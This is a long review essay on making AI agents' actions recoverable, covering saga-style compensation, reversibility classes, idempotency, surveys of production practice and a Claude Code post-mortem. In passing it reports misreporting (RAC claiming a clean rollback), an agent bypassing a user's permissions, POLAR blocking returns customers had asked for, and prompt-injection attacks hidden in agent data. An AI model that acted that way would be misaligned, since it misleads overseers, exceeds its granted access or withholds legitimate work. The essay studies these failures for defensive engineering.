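Databases have long solved a simpler version of this problem with transactions, which group changes so that either all take effect or none do. A transaction often locks its data until it ends, which is impractical when a job lasts for hours or involves several companies' systems. In 1987, Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed the saga, which splits a long job into short transactions and gives each one a compensating action. If the fourth step fails, the system runs the compensating actions for steps three, two and one, in that order. *SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies the same pattern to language-model agents that book trips, where cancelling a hotel compensates for reserving it.

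Suppose the refund agent also handles exchanges, and a customer wants to swap the broken $40 kettle for a $55 model. The agent charges the difference, emails a confirmation and takes a kettle out of stock. Then it tries to book a courier, but the booking fails because the courier doesn't serve the customer's address.

| Step | Repair | How complete the repair is |
|---|---|---|
| Charge $15 | Refund $15 | Compensated. The customer has the money back, but the shop may lose the card fee |
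| Email "your new kettle is on its way" | Send a correction | Neither restored nor fully compensated. The customer may already have thrown the old kettle away |
| Reduce stock from 12 to 11 | Add one kettle back | Restored, unless the shop turned a buyer away in the meantime |
| Book a courier (failed) | Check that no booking exists | Nothing to repair if the booking really failed |

Even the stock count can be restored incorrectly. If another customer has bought a kettle since, the count is now 10, and restoring the old value of 12 would make it one too high. Adding one gives the correct count of 11.

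A strict saga would restore the stock, email a correction and then refund the charge. But the correction should tell the customer that the money is on its way back, which the agent can't confirm until the refund has gone through. It would be better to refund first and send the email last. Reverse order is a good default because later steps usually depend on earlier ones, but compensating actions can also depend on one another.

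The shop could avoid most of this by reordering the original steps. If the agent reserves the kettle, books the courier, charges the card and only then sends the email, a failed booking leaves only the reservation to undo.

### An algorithm for running compensations

Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, built software that does this repair work for an existing agent. They work at the software company WSO2 and the University of Stuttgart, and WSO2 publishes the code. RAC works in six steps:

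1. Before each tool call, it writes the tool's name and inputs to a log and marks the call as pending.
2. It runs the call and marks it as completed or failed.
3. After a failure that looks temporary, it waits and tries again. If that doesn't work, it asks a language model for another tool that could do the job.
4. If there is no alternative, it rebuilds the run from the log and sorts the calls so that later ones come before those they depended on.
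5. For each call, it looks up the compensating tool, fills in the inputs from the original call and its result, and runs it.
6. It adds a summary to the agent's context, so that the agent knows what has happened and can decide what to do next.

The developer's settings or a tool's own definition can pair the tool with one that undoes it, such as "book flight" with "cancel flight". If neither lists a pair, a language model guesses one.

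The retry in step 3 is risky for payments. If the provider's reply is lost after a charge, RAC could charge the customer again, much as Red Hat's agent kept opening duplicate tickets. In the published pseudocode, the rollback works through completed calls, so it could also miss a payment that went through but was logged as failed. If one compensating action fails, the rollback stops and reports an error. In the kettle exchange, a fault in the stock system would leave the $15 charge in place until a person read the report.

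RAC also treats any tool without a compensating action as having no side effects. In the exchange, it would restore the stock and refund the $15, but it could not unsend the email. It would then report a clean rollback even though the customer still expected a kettle. Perera and colleagues acknowledge that this is a simplification, but argue that a harmless command such as "print" has no "unprint", so an error for every tool without a counterpart would block a lot of normal work. They add that no other compensation system could undo such an action either. Both points are true, but they don't justify reporting a clean rollback. RAC could list the calls it could not compensate, and staff could then write to the customer.

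The evaluation compares RAC with a plain agent, the same agent prompted to recover from failures, and SagaLLM. All ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the customer-service tests, an agent could also succeed by declining a task if it left no side effects.

| Test | Plain agent | Prompted to recover | SagaLLM | RAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline service | 82% | 82% | 97% | 97% |
| Retail service | 90% | 91% | 98% | 100% |
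| Telecom service | 45% | not tested | 100% | 99% |
| A machine breaks down briefly | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| A machine breaks down for good | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| The third of three flight bookings fails | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

In the telecom tests, SagaLLM nearly always declined and completed only 2% of the tasks, while RAC completed 99%. SagaLLM also used far more tokens on planning problems, including one where it used 250,000 and RAC used 10,000. SagaLLM draws up a full plan in advance and makes a new one when something unexpected happens.

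The flight bookings are the clearest test of undo, because the agent has to cancel two successful bookings after the third fails. RAC did this in two runs out of three, and it recorded 15 compensating actions where two would have been enough. When Perera and colleagues repeated the test with the stronger GPT-5.4, RAC failed all three times, as did every other method. Three runs per task are too few to rank the methods, and the paper gives inconsistent results for RAC on one planning problem, with three successes in one table and one in another. The SagaLLM results come from a version that Perera and colleagues had to repair, because the published code didn't run.

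Chang and Geng's tests provide little evidence about undoing real actions, because "rolling back" meant revising a timetable rather than canceling real bookings. They used four planning problems, including a Thanksgiving dinner in Boston where one guest's flight arrives three hours late. Claude 3.7 made a new schedule that left the oven unattended and put dinner half an hour late, although the prompt prohibited both. SagaLLM guards against such errors by storing the constraints outside the conversation and giving them to small checking agents, which is useful for a long task.

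STRATUS applies the idea to cloud computing, where agents repair faults in running services. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes how STRATUS divides a repair into small transactions, each with a checkpoint, and keeps a stack of the actions taken. It uses a severity score to decide whether to keep a transaction. If the transaction is rejected, an undo agent reverses the actions on the stack. This suits cloud systems well because an engineer can often reverse a configuration change exactly, and because the severity score, which the refund agent lacks, can show when a repair has made things worse.

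### Five classes of reversibility

RAC's assumption fails because a tool with no compensating action could be harmless or could have permanent effects. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, Two Much Labs, 2026) proposes five classes that separate these cases. The examples below apply these classes to the refund shop.

| Class | Meaning | Suggested rule | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | No outside effect | Act freely | Look up an order |
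| R1 | Exactly restorable | Act, then notify | Edit an internal note after saving the old text |
| R2 | Compensable at a known, limited cost | Ask, or act within an approved budget | Charge a card |
| R3 | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time | Pay a refund |
| R4 | Irreversible | Never act alone | Email a customer |

A refund should be classed as harder to undo than a charge, because the shop can return a charge by itself but needs the customer's cooperation to recover a refund.

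An agent's action can be undone exactly only if three conditions hold. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full. The agent, or whoever it acts for, must already have the authority to restore that state without anyone else's help. Outsiders must not have seen, received or acted on the changed state. For example, a log of a public web page's old text meets the first condition, but the third fails if outsiders have already read the changed page.

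The third condition is stricter than most people's idea of undo, and researchers disagree about it. Zhai and colleagues class a sent email as compensable because the agent can send a correction, while Waghmare and Sufi class it as irreversible because the recipient has read it. Treating the email as irreversible is safer when deciding what an agent may do alone, although the shop should still send the correction.

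To try the classes on real tools, they labelled 536 tools from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. They put 333 tools in R0, 31 in R1, 18 in R2, 39 in R3 and 115 in R4. As a rough test of RAC's assumption, about a quarter of the 448 tools labelled either harmless (R0) or irreversible (R4) are irreversible, and RAC would treat most of those as harmless unless it found a compensating action for them.

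MCP lets a tool's maker attach hints, such as "read-only" or "destructive". Waghmare and Sufi converted these hints into their own classes for the 481 tools where they could compare the results with their labels, and 118 didn't match. The hints cannot express compensation, so they misclassify every comparable R2 tool. Judged against the labels, an agent that followed the hints would act without required approval for 20 tools and ask for unnecessary approval for 41.

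None of this shows that the labels are right. They are AI-assisted drafts, and only Sufi, one of the two authors, reviewed them. For 139 of the 148 tools he rated, he approved an AI's suggestions in batches. Even so, only 75 of his ratings matched the drafts, and most of the others were more severe than the drafts. He disagreed most about the most useful class, "exactly restorable", and confirmed that label for only one of the 31 tools that had it in the draft.

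A tool's name may not be enough to assign it a fixed label. In Waghmare and Sufi's browser tests, reopening a closed tab restored unsaved text in a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari. A team that adopts these classes should label its own tools and test each undo in its own systems before letting the agent rely on them.

### When undo destroys other people's work

Waghmare and Sufi also tested three ways to undo an agent's edit to a text file after someone else had changed another paragraph. Restoring the snapshot from before the edit removed the agent's change but also erased the other person's work in all four versions of the file. A more cautious method restored the snapshot only if nobody had changed the file since the agent's edit, so it preserved the other person's work but left the agent's edit in place. A three-way merge, which compares the file before the agent's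 edit, after it and now, removed the agent's edit and kept the other person's paragraph. When both edits were on the same line, the merge stopped and left the decision to a person.

The tests with Git, a system that records versions of files, show that an undo command can remove the wrong change. The agent saved a commit, a colleague saved another on top of it, and the harness then ran the standard command to undo the last commit. This removed the colleague's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place, though the colleague's file was still on disk.

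The agent created a table in SQLite, a small database, and another user then added a row to it. Deleting the table returned the database to its exact original state but also destroyed the user's row. A test that only compared the database before and after would have counted this as a perfect undo. Any test of undo therefore has to check both that the mistake is gone and that everyone else's later work is still there.

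A conditional update did much better. It restores the old value only if the record still contains what the agent wrote. If the refund agent changes a customer's address by mistake and the customer then corrects it, the condition fails and the corrected address stays in the record.

These were small tests on purpose-built files and databases, with two to four versions of each case. They show that the failures happen, but not how often. The later edits also came one at a time, so the tests don't cover someone changing a record while the undo is running. *DART* (2026) similarly concludes that agents with several dependent steps need saved checkpoints for a local repair, but that the software also needs a rule for deciding which checkpoints it can return to without losing later work that should stay.

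### Paying twice after a restore

Restoring a checkpoint can also create new damage. The restored agent has no memory of any payment it made after the checkpoint, so it may pay again. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a simulated bank. The agent repeated the transfer in all ten runs where the harness restored it after a transfer, and in none of the ten runs without a restore.

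The usual protection is an idempotency key, a unique label that the software sends with a request. If the bank receives the same key again, it returns the first result without moving money again. This works only if the second request carries the same key, and the agent in this experiment made up a new reference each time, so the bank treated the requests as two separate transfers. A restored agent may also still hold an approval it has already used and could use it again, so the system that checks approvals has to keep its own record of which ones have been used.

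*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measured how well several protections work. It ran each task twice, once normally and once with a fault, and counted how often an agent that could do the task normally also completed it after the fault without duplicating anything. The table shows results for two commercial models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, on four tasks.

| Method | Fault before the change | Fault halfway through | Change made, reply lost |
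|---|---|---|---|
| Try again | 77% | 0% | 43% |
| Send an idempotency key | 77% | 0% | 46% |
| Check what happened, then try again | 77% | 26% | 75% |

Retrying an action is safe when the first attempt has changed nothing. If the action may have gone through but the reply was lost, retrying is safe only if the other system detects the repeated request, so checking first helps a lot. When the fault leaves a change half finished, almost nothing works. The 26% comes entirely from one task, where the harness could detect that a new cloud service was already running and move on to the next step.

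Idempotency keys do badly in this table because only three of the 12 simulated services in the main study supported them. On those three, the agents always recovered. When Sah and colleagues added support to all 12, recovery after a lost reply rose from 33% to 97%, with no duplicates. A shop that plans to rely on keys should first ask whether its payment provider honours them. These results come from simulations with a single fault in each run. Sah and colleagues also describe a fault during a compensating action, but they haven't tested it.

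The harness has to create the key, because the model can't be relied on to produce the same one when it retries a call. In *UndoBench*, the harness calculated the key from the task and the call's inputs. For the refund agent, this method has two weaknesses. If the agent words a payment note differently when it retries, the key changes and the customer gets two refunds. And if a customer is owed two identical refunds for two broken mugs, the provider will treat the second as a repeat. A key based on the item in the order, such as "order 5512, second mug, refund", avoids both problems.

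The shop can also use an effect log to avoid repeating actions. *Beyond Static Endpoints* (2026) describes ToolPro, a system that records the result of every completed call that changes something. If the agent's program runs again, ToolPro returns the recorded result instead of repeating the call. Calls that only read data go through as usual. *ACRFence* proposes a log in which a language model decides whether a new request means the same as an old one, but nobody has built it yet.

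The shop must store this log outside the checkpoint, or restoring the agent will erase the record that was supposed to prevent the second payment. If the provider's reply is lost, the call is never marked "completed", so the log can't show whether the payment went through. The harness then has to check with the provider whether the payment exists before trying again.

### Undo compared with prevention

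Even when a mistake can be fully undone, undoing it may cost more than the mistake did. The midnight release caused 300 wrong payments of $6 each, or $1,800 in all. If reclaiming each payment takes ten minutes, staff would spend 50 hours on the work, and if half the customers pay the money back, the shop would recover $900. The shop would probably write the money off instead. Preventing the payments would have been much cheaper, but each kind of prevention has its own drawbacks.

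Approval is the most obvious kind. Waghmare and Sufi counted the calls in 2,158 recorded benchmark runs at which their rules would have required a person's approval. Ordinary retail tasks averaged 1.7 approvals per run. At that rate, the refund shop would need about 17,000 approvals for 10,000 requests a day. At 30 seconds each, that is roughly 140 hours of work a day, or 18 full-time staff. Requiring approval only for payments, which end about 40% of requests, would still take 33 hours a day. People who approve thousands of routine payments are also likely to stop reading them.

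Better classification did little to reduce the number of approval requests. Over 1,209 ordinary runs, a simple rule that asks before every change would have made 1,895 requests, and Waghmare and Sufi's guard would have made 1,904. Automatic backups, which make some file edits restorable, eliminated only one request. The guard was better at stopping attacks, in which someone hides instructions in the data that an agent reads. In the 29 runs where an attack succeeded and they could identify the harmful action, the guard would have paused all 29, compared with 18 for the simple rule. It would have caught the other 11 because it treats a visit to a web page as a possible leak. All the runs were recordings of one older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so nobody approved or refused anything, and the results can't show how much harm the guard would prevent.

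A team could instead let software refuse any action that it can't reverse. *POLAR* does this by searching for a sequence of calls that would undo the proposed one, and blocking the call if it finds none that is good enough. Kang and colleagues tested it with six models in three kinds of customer service. Average scores rose in eight of the 18 combinations. Four weaker models gained 11 to 18 percentage points on airline tasks. In retail, the score of the open model GPT-OSS-120B fell from 46% to 21%, partly because *POLAR* blocked its attempts 150 times when it tried to process returns that customers had asked for.

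The airline gains may have little to do with reversibility. Kang and colleagues also tested a version that blocked nearly every change, and it did as well as the full one. This is probably because an agent that never changes anything could pass the 24 of 50 airline tasks that *Veritas* found to need no change. *POLAR*'s airline scores all fell between 39% and 54%, an improvement for the weak models and a decline for the strong ones. A refund agent blocked from nearly every change would be very safe, but it would rarely pay a refund.

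*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) lists six options between allowing and forbidding an action: pause it, pass it to a person, narrow the agent's permissions, change the inputs, defer the action or roll it back. Tallam works at Kamiwaza, which sells AI software to companies. Tallam has tested only the design's core, which took a few millionths of a second per decision, so such rules needn't slow an agent down.

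For the refund agent, deferring looks like the best of these. Suppose the shop holds every payment for two hours before sending it to the provider. The alarm on refunded delivery charges would go off within an hour or so of the faulty release, while all the wrong payments were still waiting, and staff could cancel them. During those two hours, the shop can exactly undo a payment that would be hard to recover once sent. The delay would matter little to customers, since card refunds often take days to arrive anyway. The shop would have to hold emails about the payment too. A delay helps only if something detects the fault in time, so without the alarm the shop would make the same 300 payments two hours later.

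Staging extends this to whole tasks. *Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, 2026) describes a data-analysis agent that works in a separate workspace and keeps only the changes that pass validation. On standard benchmarks, it scored 10.6% higher than the best existing agents. Staging works well for files and code, which the harness controls until the end of the task. The refund agent could also prepare an exchange as a draft, but it has to contact the courier to find out whether they will accept a booking.

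Limits and narrower permissions help when nobody notices an error in time. The $100 cap limits the loss from any one payment, and a daily limit on refunded delivery charges would have stopped most of the $6 errors. Narrower permissions can prevent some mistakes. If the payment tool accepts only an item from the order and calculates the amount itself, the agent cannot add the delivery charge. The agent can still refund the wrong item, so the shop needs a tested way to correct that.

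## What teams running agents report in surveys and interviews

Few companies publish how they test, record and restrict their agents, so most of what we know about ordinary practice comes from asking the people who build them. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) is the most careful study of this kind so far. Most of the researchers work at the University of California, Berkeley, and others work at IBM and the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo. Both companies also supported the research with gifts, as did Amazon, Google and SAP.

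### Who answered

The researchers interviewed the developers of 20 agents between April and November 2025. They started with large technology companies in their own professional network and widened the search from there. Fourteen of the agents were in full production and six were pilots with real users. The researchers also received 306 responses to a separate survey, which they advertised at a Berkeley conference, an online course and a developers' meetup, and on social media. People who worked on several agents had to choose one, preferably the one they knew best or the most developed.

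The main results cover 86 responses about agents in production or pilot use. The other 220 weren't all about prototypes, because every question was optional and only 111 people said what stage their agent had reached. The questions about evaluation and priorities came in an additional part that people could skip, and most did. The percentages in the paper therefore correspond to small counts:

| Finding | Count | Percentage | Range allowed by chance |
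|---|---|---|---|
| People check the agent's output | 23 of 31 | 74% | 57–86% |
| A model judge checks it | 16 of 31 | 52% | 35–68% |
| The agent takes at most ten steps before it needs a person | 41 of 60 | 68% | 56–79% |
| Core technical performance ranked first | 11 of 29 | 38% | 23–56% |
| Compliance and user trust ranked first | 5 of 29 | 17% | 8–35% |
| Transparency and governance ranked first | 1 of 29 | 3% | 1–17% |

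The 95% confidence ranges in the last column assume a random sample of teams, which the respondents were not. People who attend a Berkeley conference on agents probably follow the research more closely than most developers, and the interviews include only teams whose employers let them talk. Most of the interviewed teams are in the Americas. *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), an interview study of 19 people who build products on language models, also recruited through professional networks, social media and conferences, so it probably shares many of these biases.

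### How teams check deployed agents

Pan and colleagues write in their abstract that 74% of teams "depend primarily on human evaluation", but their survey question doesn't support the word "primarily". Respondents could tick every method that gave them confidence in their agent's output, and weren't asked which one mattered most. The human methods also included users checking citations for themselves, so the 74% isn't the share of teams in which a person tests a new version before release.

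In the interviews, teams said that experts help write test cases during development and often approve the agent's proposals once it is live. Every interviewed team that used a model judge also used human reviewers. In two of them, one handling insurance approvals and one supporting cloud engineers, the judge scores its confidence in each answer, and experts review the answers with low scores and a random sample of the rest. The random sample matters more than the low-scoring answers if the judge's confidence scores are as unreliable as those Rabanser and colleagues measured in agents.

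Fifteen of the 20 teams had no benchmark set (a curated set of tasks with expected outputs). They relied on user feedback, production monitoring and A/B tests, which give different users different versions and compare the results. Of the other five, one team wrote its set from scratch with experts, and four built theirs from old test cases, logs or support tickets.

The teams gave practical reasons for not having a labelled test set. Collecting and labelling data in a regulated field can take months. A company that builds voice agents has different tools and dialogue for every customer, so one test set wouldn't work for all of them. The insurance agent's developers may find out about a mistake only when a claim loses money or a patient's approval comes late. None of these reasons applies to the refund agent, because the policy and order records determine the right answer in most cases.

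### How teams limit the harm

Many of the interviewed teams restrict what the agent can do instead of trying to make it correct every time. Six give their agents read-only access to data. One of these agents diagnoses faults in live services and writes a report for engineers, who make the repair. Three teams use sandboxes, isolated copies of a system. For example, an agent that converts old code works in a mirrored environment, and its changes reach the real code only after automatic checks. Another team puts a layer of simplified tools between the agent and the production systems. One gives the agent the same permissions as the person using it, but reports that the agent can bypass them when a tool's permissions conflict with a document's.

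Sixteen of the 20 agents follow a workflow that developers laid out in advance. The insurance agent, for example, always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews the medical need, then identifies risks. It has some freedom within each step but can't change the order. Only one team lets its agent explore freely, and only inside a sandbox.

Read-only access would be awkward for the refund agent, because its job is to pay people. It could draft refunds for staff to send, but approving every payment would take the shop's staff about 33 hours of work a day. Read-only access suits agents that produce a few valuable recommendations for experts who would have looked at the problem anyway.

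The ten-step figure also doesn't measure whether a person sees an agent's actions before they take effect. The question was how many steps an agent can take "until user input is required", and that input could simply be the customer's next message. In the broken-kettle example, the refund agent looked up the order, paid $46 and replied in fewer than ten steps. It would count among the 68%, although nobody approved the payment. Step limits do still make runs cheaper and easier to follow.

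Pan and colleagues conclude that teams achieve reliability more through system design than through better models. The interviews are good evidence that developers believe this, but they can't show that it is true because the study has no comparison group of failed agents, some of which may also have had read-only access and fixed workflows.

### What the ranking says about ownership

Among respondents, 38% ranked core technical performance first, 17% compliance and 3% governance. This is weak evidence that teams neglect ownership, because the 3% is one person.

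Pan and colleagues present the answers as a ranking of challenges, but they asked people to sort categories "from most to least important for ongoing development and production deployment", so the ranking doesn't show which categories were most difficult. A team may consider accountability essential but have settled it long ago, or may rank it last because nobody has thought about it. The governance category also combined accountability with explaining decisions and avoiding bias, so even a high rank wouldn't have shown that people were worried about who answers for the agent.

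Most respondents who gave their role were engineers, so it isn't surprising that they put robustness first. A risk manager or lawyer at the same company might have ranked the categories in the opposite order. The 47 questions didn't cover whether the agent had a named owner, who could stop it, or whether the team had an incident plan. The study therefore gives a fair idea of what engineers work on but almost no information about ownership.

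Software buyers give a different answer, partly because they were asked a different question. In Jitterbit's *‘AI Accountability’ tops list of enterprise requirements for new AI tools*, 47% called accountability the most important factor when evaluating a new tool. Jitterbit, which sells automation software, defines accountability as security, auditability and guardrails. That definition doesn't require anyone at the customer's company to be responsible for the product.

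### Why so many companies have withdrawn an agent

Sinch, which sells messaging, voice and email services to businesses, ran a much larger survey. According to Sinch's *About “The AI Production Paradox” research* (2026), an independent panel company recruited 2,527 people in ten countries in January 2026. All were directors or more senior, worked at companies with at least 1,000 employees, and were responsible for using AI in customer communications. The survey excluded companies with no plans to use AI for this.

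Sinch's *Production is where the real story starts* (2026) reports that 74% of respondents said their company had rolled back or shut down a live agent because of a "governance failure". About 31% of respondents gave leaked personal data as the reason, 21% a false statement or a risk to the brand, 17% being unable to audit what the agent had done, and 6% another reason. Among companies that described their guardrails as fully mature, 81% had withdrawn an agent.

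The 74% applies only to companies that had put an agent into production. Sinch reports that 62% of its sample had done so, which means about 46% of all the companies surveyed had withdrawn an agent. A company that restored the previous day's prompt for an hour would also give the same answer as one that abandoned its agent for good. The question asks whether a company has "ever" withdrawn an agent, so the answer depends on how many agents it has had and for how long. If each agent has a 10% chance of being withdrawn, a company with 13 agents has a 75% chance of at least one withdrawal.

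Sinch attributes the 81% to better monitoring, which lets companies with mature controls notice agent failures that others miss. Sinch employee Gunnar Grosch adds in the company's *The rollback rate is the wrong metric* that organisations with no rollbacks probably fail just as often and haven't found out yet.

Sinch's *The visibility gap that’s dividing leaders* (2026) offers some support for this. In it, 78% of technical leaders reported rollbacks, compared with 69% of business leaders. Some business leaders probably don't know about rollbacks that happened, so the true figure may be higher than 74%. But this shows only that news of a rollback doesn't reach everyone in a company, not that better monitoring led to more rollbacks.

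At least three other explanations fit the 81% equally well:

- **The controls came afterwards.** A shop that withdrew its refund agent in 2025 and then added alarms and a payment cap would appear in the survey as a mature company with a rollback.
- **Mature companies have more agents.** In financial services, Sinch found that each step up in guardrail maturity doubled a company's likelihood of being at the most advanced level of deployment. In the example above, 16 agents instead of 13 would raise the chance of a withdrawal from 75% to 81%, with no difference in monitoring.
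- **The maturity ratings are unreliable.** In healthcare, 36% of top executives called their guardrails fully mature, compared with 18% of the directors and managers who build them.

Regional differences are also much larger than the seven-point gap between mature companies and the average. The rate is 63% in North America, 83% in the Asia-Pacific region and 90% in France. Sinch attributes the French figure to enforcement by the country's data protection authority, which has more to do with legal pressure than with monitoring. People in different countries also tend to answer surveys differently.

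Better detection probably explains part of the 81%, since a company can't withdraw an agent over a fault it hasn't noticed. To find out how much, Sinch would need to know when each company introduced its controls, how many agents it was running, and how long each fault lasted before someone noticed. If the explanation is right, companies should notice faults sooner after introducing the controls, and rollbacks per agent should rise at first.

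Sinch uses the same figure to support two different arguments. Grosch treats a rollback as a sign that the system works. But Sinch's *Pilot purgatory is over* (2026) argues that mature teams would roll back less if governance were the solution, and that communications infrastructure should supply many of the safety systems that engineers now build themselves. Sinch sells such infrastructure, and the interpretation is its own, though it says it had no part in recruiting respondents and didn't direct the findings.

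### Tracing, testing and stopping an agent

Several other surveys cover individual parts of the pipeline. LangChain's *State of Agent Engineering* has 1,340 responses from late 2025, 63% from technology companies and about half from companies with fewer than 100 people. LangChain sells software for tracing and testing agents. ISACA (2026), a professional association for IT auditors and security staff, polled more than 3,400 people and published further results in *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026). Its questions cover AI systems in general, not only agents. ISACA sells courses and certificates in AI auditing. Two news reports have more recent figures, Pogorelec's *AI agent observability is struggling to keep up with hallucinations* (2026) and Plumb's *Share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (2026).

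| Practice or gap | Share | Who answered |
|---|---|---|
| Has some telemetry | 94% | LangChain, teams with agents in production |
| Can trace individual steps and tool calls | 71.5% | The same teams |
| Evaluates live runs | 44.8% | The same teams |
| Does no evaluation at all | 22.8% | The same teams |
| Runs tests on stored cases | 52.4% | LangChain, all respondents |
| Can't measure the quality of agents' output | 56% | Pogorelec, IT professionals |
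| Lets some changes go live on automated results alone, or will within a year | 56% | Plumb, companies with autonomous agents |
| People approve most AI actions beforehand | 36% | ISACA |
| Could halt an AI system within an hour | 32% | ISACA |
| Doesn't know how quickly it could halt one | 56% | ISACA |
| Doesn't know whether a shutdown process is documented | 39% | ISACA |
| Doesn't know who would be responsible for serious harm | 20% | ISACA |

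Nearly every team with a live agent collects telemetry, but more than half of the IT professionals can't measure the quality of their agents' output. Telemetry doesn't always reveal bad output. In the broken-kettle trace, every step had the status OK, but the payment was wrong. Telemetry is more common than testing, probably because a team can buy tracing and switch it on in a day, whereas testing requires someone who knows the refund policy to decide what counts as a correct refund.

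About half of LangChain's respondents test on stored cases, compared with a quarter of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed. The definitions differ, since a LangChain respondent could count a handful of saved prompts as a test set, while Pan and colleagues required expected outputs. With only 20 interviews, chance may also explain some of the gap. The two sources report similar use of model judges, at 52% and 53%, but neither figure measures how good the tests are. More than a fifth of LangChain's teams with live agents do no evaluation. This is more worrying because people who answer a survey by a company that sells testing tools are probably more interested in testing than most.

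Surveys also give different figures for human oversight. ISACA's 36% is about half of the 74% in *Measuring Agents in Production* and the 73% of tool calls in Anthropic's telemetry that seemed to involve a person. Another 26% of ISACA's respondents said that people review selected actions afterwards, and 11% said that people step in when an alarm goes off, which brings the total to 73%. The close match is partly luck, because the three sources measure different things, but it suggests that "a person is involved" often means that someone checks later, for example after a refund has been paid.

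Plumb reports that the share of companies that let changes go live without human review, or plan to, fell from 75% in July 2026 to 56% in August. Companies rarely change their release rules that fast, so a different mix of respondents seems a more likely cause than a sudden loss of trust. The figure also groups companies that already skip human review with those that only plan to.

ISACA's results are the best available on incident plans, and they are discouraging. Only 43% of respondents were highly confident that their organisation could investigate a serious AI incident and explain it to leaders or regulators. Some of the many "don't know" answers may come from auditors who lack information that the on-call engineer has. Still, a security officer who learns of a leak and doesn't know how to stop the agent will lose time finding out. At the refund shop, the delivery-charge fault causes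 about 12 wrong payments an hour, so it would do little harm if the company could halt the agent within the hour. A leak of customer data could do far more damage in the same time.

Among ISACA's respondents, 28% said the board or executives would ultimately be responsible for serious harm, 18% named the chief information or technology officer, and 13% the chief information security officer. These answers cover who takes the blame, but an agent's owner also has to be able to have it stopped at any hour, which a board can't do. Good figures on how many agents have a named owner who can do this seem to be missing, as they are for canary releases, release manifests and tested ways of undoing an agent's actions.

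### Whether the 2025 picture still holds

When Pan and colleagues interviewed teams, the leading models the teams named were Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3, which are now several generations old. Teams still seem to restrict their agents. Lorica (2026), in *Something keeps showing up in AI agent deployments*, looked at banks, utilities, manufacturers and retailers in November and found that their agents still generally work within clear limits. At the American utility Duke Energy, agents coordinate simulations for grid planning, and engineers review the results and make the decisions. DBS, a bank in Singapore, uses chains of 70 to 80 specialised agents to help prepare credit memos, and people are responsible for the final analysis.

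Model upgrades are still a problem. One of the teams in the 2025 interviews kept old models running beside new ones because an upgrade could break its agent. Murphy (2026), in *Rein in AI agents and retest when models change, IT leaders warn*, reported that technology leaders still counted model changes and agents' permissions among their challenges for 2027, but spoke to only seven of them. Among ISACA's respondents, 38% now report a comprehensive written policy, up from 28% in 2025.

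Lorica warns that most published results come from vendors or companies that use the agents. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a review of academic and industry sources, similarly found that most evaluations in live systems appear in academic papers, while most unevaluated claims appear in industry publications. One such claim comes from Sentry, a monitoring software vendor, which reports that its users resolve incidents 20–30% faster.

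The ten-step limit is the finding most likely to be out of date. DBS's chain of 70 agents takes far more than ten steps before a person reads the memo, and Anthropic's telemetry shows that its coding agent's longest runs nearly doubled in length in about three months. The DBS chain may still be safer than the refund agent, because a credit analyst reads the memo before the bank lends money. A new survey would be more useful if it measured what an agent can change before a person sees the change, rather than how many steps the agent takes.

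## What companies learned from releases that made agents worse

Surveys give a rough count of the companies that have withdrawn an agent, but few details of what went wrong. Some AI companies have published these details in post-mortems, the fullest of which come from Anthropic and OpenAI. Most of the faults they describe lasted for days or weeks because the agents kept working, but less well.

Ordinary outages are much easier to notice. On 22 September 2026, requests to several Claude models began to fail at 00:50 UTC. Anthropic's status page *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026) records that the company posted a notice seven minutes later, identified the cause within half an hour and had everything working after 80 minutes.

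### Three changes to Claude Code

In March 2026, users of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code began to complain that it had got worse. On 23 April, in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company traced the complaints to three changes in the harness.

One change lowered the default reasoning effort, the setting that controls how long the model thinks. At high effort, Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the screen seemed frozen. Anthropic's tests showed that medium effort gave slightly worse results and much shorter waits on most tasks, so on 4 March it made medium the default for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic had measured and accepted the loss of quality, but it misjudged what users wanted. When they complained, it added notices and a selector to make the setting easier to change, but most users stayed on medium. It restored high effort on 7 April.

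Shortly before that, Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, posting on Hacker News as bcherny, still called medium effort "a sweet spot" for most users and pointed out that a dialog had told users about the change. One developer replied that they had only learned of it when output quality collapsed, which cost them about a day's work. The number of people who keep a default setting is therefore a poor measure of how many are happy with it.

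The second change contained a bug. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so the model can see why it made each edit. On 26 March, Anthropic released an update that was supposed to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. By then the conversation has dropped out of the cache and the servers have to process it again, so deleting old reasoning reduces that work. But the update kept deleting reasoning on every later turn. The agent continued editing files with less and less record of why, so it repeated itself and chose odd tools. The deletions also caused more cache misses, which Anthropic believes used up customers' allowances faster. The bug affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 until 10 April.

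The change had passed human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. The bug appeared only after a session had been idle for an hour, so tests that ran without a pause missed it. Many staff were also using a different build from customers. Two unrelated experiments made the bug harder to reproduce. One of them changed how the program displayed reasoning, which hid the bug in most command-line sessions even when engineers tried the public build. The engineers took over a week to find and confirm the cause. The refund agent could have a similar fault if a customer answers its question the next morning, so the shop's test suite needs a few cases with a long pause in the middle.

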